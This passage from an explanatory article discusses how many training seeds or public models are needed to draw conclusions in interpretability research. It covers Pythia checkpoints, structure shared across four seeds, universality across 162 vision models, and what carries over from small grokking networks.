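As with the time to grok, average times for the small models are too low if they leave out the censored runs, which never solved the task. The timing is also approximate because checkpoints late in training are 1,000 steps apart, and a Pythia model processes about two billion words and word pieces between them. A change that looks instantaneous from one checkpoint to the next could have been gradual.

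Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely internal cause. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the increase in the probability of the correct answer. The intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but their main figure shows its effect in only one training run per task, so it is unclear how consistently the effect holds across seeds.

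### What four agreeing seeds can exclude

Studies of a language model's internal structure can often include only four seeds. The main model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) was a small transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads. Wang and colleagues considered small changes to the weights of one head at a time and estimated whether the changes that made the model worse overall also made it worse at predicting a particular word or symbol. This gave 16 numbers for each word or symbol in its context, one per head.

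They then used a program called UMAP to draw a map in which items with similar numbers are close together. The map was long and thin, with the beginnings of words, the ends of words, digits and other types of text in different regions. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate bulge, which they called the spacing fin.

Three more models had the same architecture and type of training text but different initial weights and batch order. Wang and colleagues describe the overall structure as "remarkably similar" in all four, with some differences. Suppose every one of the four has a certain structure. The table shows how likely that would be if the structure occurred in only some runs:

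| Share of all runs with the structure | Chance that four out of four have it | Chance that three out of three have it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 73% |
| 70% | 24% | 34% |
| 50% | 6% | 13% |
| 47% | 5% | 10% |
| 37% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

If four out of four seeds show a structure, the 95% lower limit on the share of runs that have it is only about 47%, so it could be missing from half of all runs. If the researchers noticed the structure in the main model and then looked for it in the others, only the other three seeds count as a test, and the limit falls to 37%.

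Finding the same arrangement in all four seeds is strong evidence that it isn't arbitrary. If each training run produced one of ten equally likely arrangements at random, all four models would match only one time in a thousand. Wang and colleagues therefore have good reason to think that something about the task or the architecture favours this structure, but not to expect it in nearly every run.

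The calculation also assumes a clear test of whether a model has the structure, but "remarkably similar" is a judgement about pictures. The map is long and thin because one direction accounts for 95% of the variation in the main model, and many different models could have that property. The separation by type of text is more informative, since there was little of it early in training. A researcher could make the comparison stricter by writing down a rule for recognising the spacing fin before training more seeds.

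### Comparing 162 public vision models

A collection of public models can be far more varied than any set a laboratory could afford to train. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image-recognition models that differed in architecture, training task and data, to find out which properties of images recur in many of them.

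They compared the models in four steps:

1. Give every model the same 22,248 photographs of objects and record the activity in its next-to-last layer.
2. Calculate how similar this activity is for every pair of photographs.
3. Summarise the similarities with 50 dimensions per model. Each photograph gets a score on each dimension, and one dimension might have high scores for animals, another for red objects.
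4. Match each dimension with its counterpart in every other model. Its universality score is the average similarity to these counterparts, adjusted so that chance agreement gives about zero.

The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. People who looked at the highest-scoring photographs for a sample of dimensions could interpret nearly all the most universal ones, which usually grouped objects by meaning, but could not interpret 78% of the least universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (0.76).

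The most useful controls replaced the trained models with random noise, the raw pixels of the photographs or untrained networks. All three scored close to the bottom of the scale, so the agreement does not come simply from using the same photographs, from the method of analysis or from the architecture before training. None of the controls has a training history, so they cannot show whether models agree because they learned from the same data or because they descend from the same earlier model.

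### Why public models are not a random sample

Many of the 162 models are closely related. For one comparison, Mahner and colleagues used 64 of them, all trained to classify ImageNet-1K images. Another 25 came from the Taskonomy project and had the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Three models appear both in their original form and in a version whose name indicates further training on ImageNet. Developers also reuse each other's code and training settings, so even models trained on different data may share choices that nobody varied.

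Universality scores depend on the mixture of models in the comparison. Suppose a dimension has a similarity of 0.6 to its counterparts in models trained on ImageNet and 0.1 in all other models. Its universality is 0.5 if ImageNet models make up 80% of the comparison and 0.2 if they make up 20%. Each value is correct only for its own mixture, as with a pooled grok rate.

Related models also provide less independent evidence. The earlier formula for neurons within a network also applies to models within a family. If the 162 models formed 27 equal families and half of the total variance came from differences between families, they would carry as much information as about 46 unrelated models. A correlation across all the models could come mostly from one family that is low on both measures. The Taskonomy models had unusually low universality, so it would be worth checking whether the correlations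 with brain activity and human judgements also hold within families.

Mahner and colleagues tested how much their results depended on which models they selected. The ranking barely changed when they resampled only 20% of the models (a rank correlation of 0.97), and it changed somewhat more when they removed whole families (0.83). Removing families is the harder test, since a random fifth of the collection has roughly the same mix of models as the whole. Neither test can account for kinds of model that nobody has released. They acknowledge that their collection favours systems suited to tasks that people find useful.

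Public collections may also overrepresent successful runs. Developers have little reason to publish a run that became unstable or learned badly, and they normally don't list all the runs they trained. PolyPythias is an exception because it includes the two unstable models. If its developers had released only the stable runs at that size, readers could have concluded that instability never happened, when it affected two runs in ten.

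Isolating causes is also difficult in a public collection. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but several of their comparisons were small. Among ten models that learned from unlabelled images, two types of training differed by a large gap of 1.76 standard deviations, but the corrected p-value was 0.065. Among the Taskonomy models, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation. The results show that universal dimensions occur across many designs, but they don't rule out large effects of particular choices. The researchers had only the matching models that others had published, whereas in a planned study they could train more seeds of each type.

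| | Planned seed study | Collection of public models |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the population | The researchers | Many developers, for their own purposes |
| Variety | Usually one recipe | Many architectures, tasks and datasets |
| Failed runs | Available if the researchers keep them | Mostly unknown |
| Isolating one cause | Possible if only one thing changes | Limited to models that happen to match |
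| Main risk | The result holds only for this recipe | Related models count as separate evidence |

The two designs work best together. If a feature appears in many public models, a researcher can choose two or three unrelated recipes and train several seeds of each to estimate how often the feature appears.

### What carries over from modular arithmetic

Small networks are useful for developing measures and finding mistakes in them, because researchers can check the measures on hundreds of runs. Such measures sometimes also work on larger networks. Van der Wal and colleagues used weight statistics from smaller Pythia models to divide training into stages. In the 410-million-weight models, the stages from three of the four smaller sizes closely tracked which seeds ended with poor accuracy. This evidence is limited, because there were only ten runs and two of them were unstable. The method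 also gave no early warning, since reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The rates do not carry over in the same way. Even within the Pythia family, two of the ten runs at the largest size were unstable, compared with none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes. The share of models that learned to continue a repeated sequence also changed with size. If a rate changes between neighbouring sizes of one family, there is no reason to expect a grok rate measured on a network with 12,000 weights to apply to a model with billions.

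Some of the quantities do not have the same meaning. "Time to grok", for example, would need a new definition before anyone could compare it between grokking networks and Pythia models. Unlike a grokking network, a Pythia model goes through its training data, 300 billion words and word pieces, only about once, so there is usually no point at which it has fitted its training examples but not yet generalised. Baherwani and colleagues make a similar distinction between grokking and the sudden drops in training loss that they study.

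Researchers who have compute for only a few large runs can first use many small models to find out which outcomes are possible and to choose the measure and its threshold. They can then train the large models with several seeds and keep a record of the runs. Copies that branch from one large checkpoint, as in the Qwen experiment, can add evidence about the last part of training using little compute, but they should count as one family.
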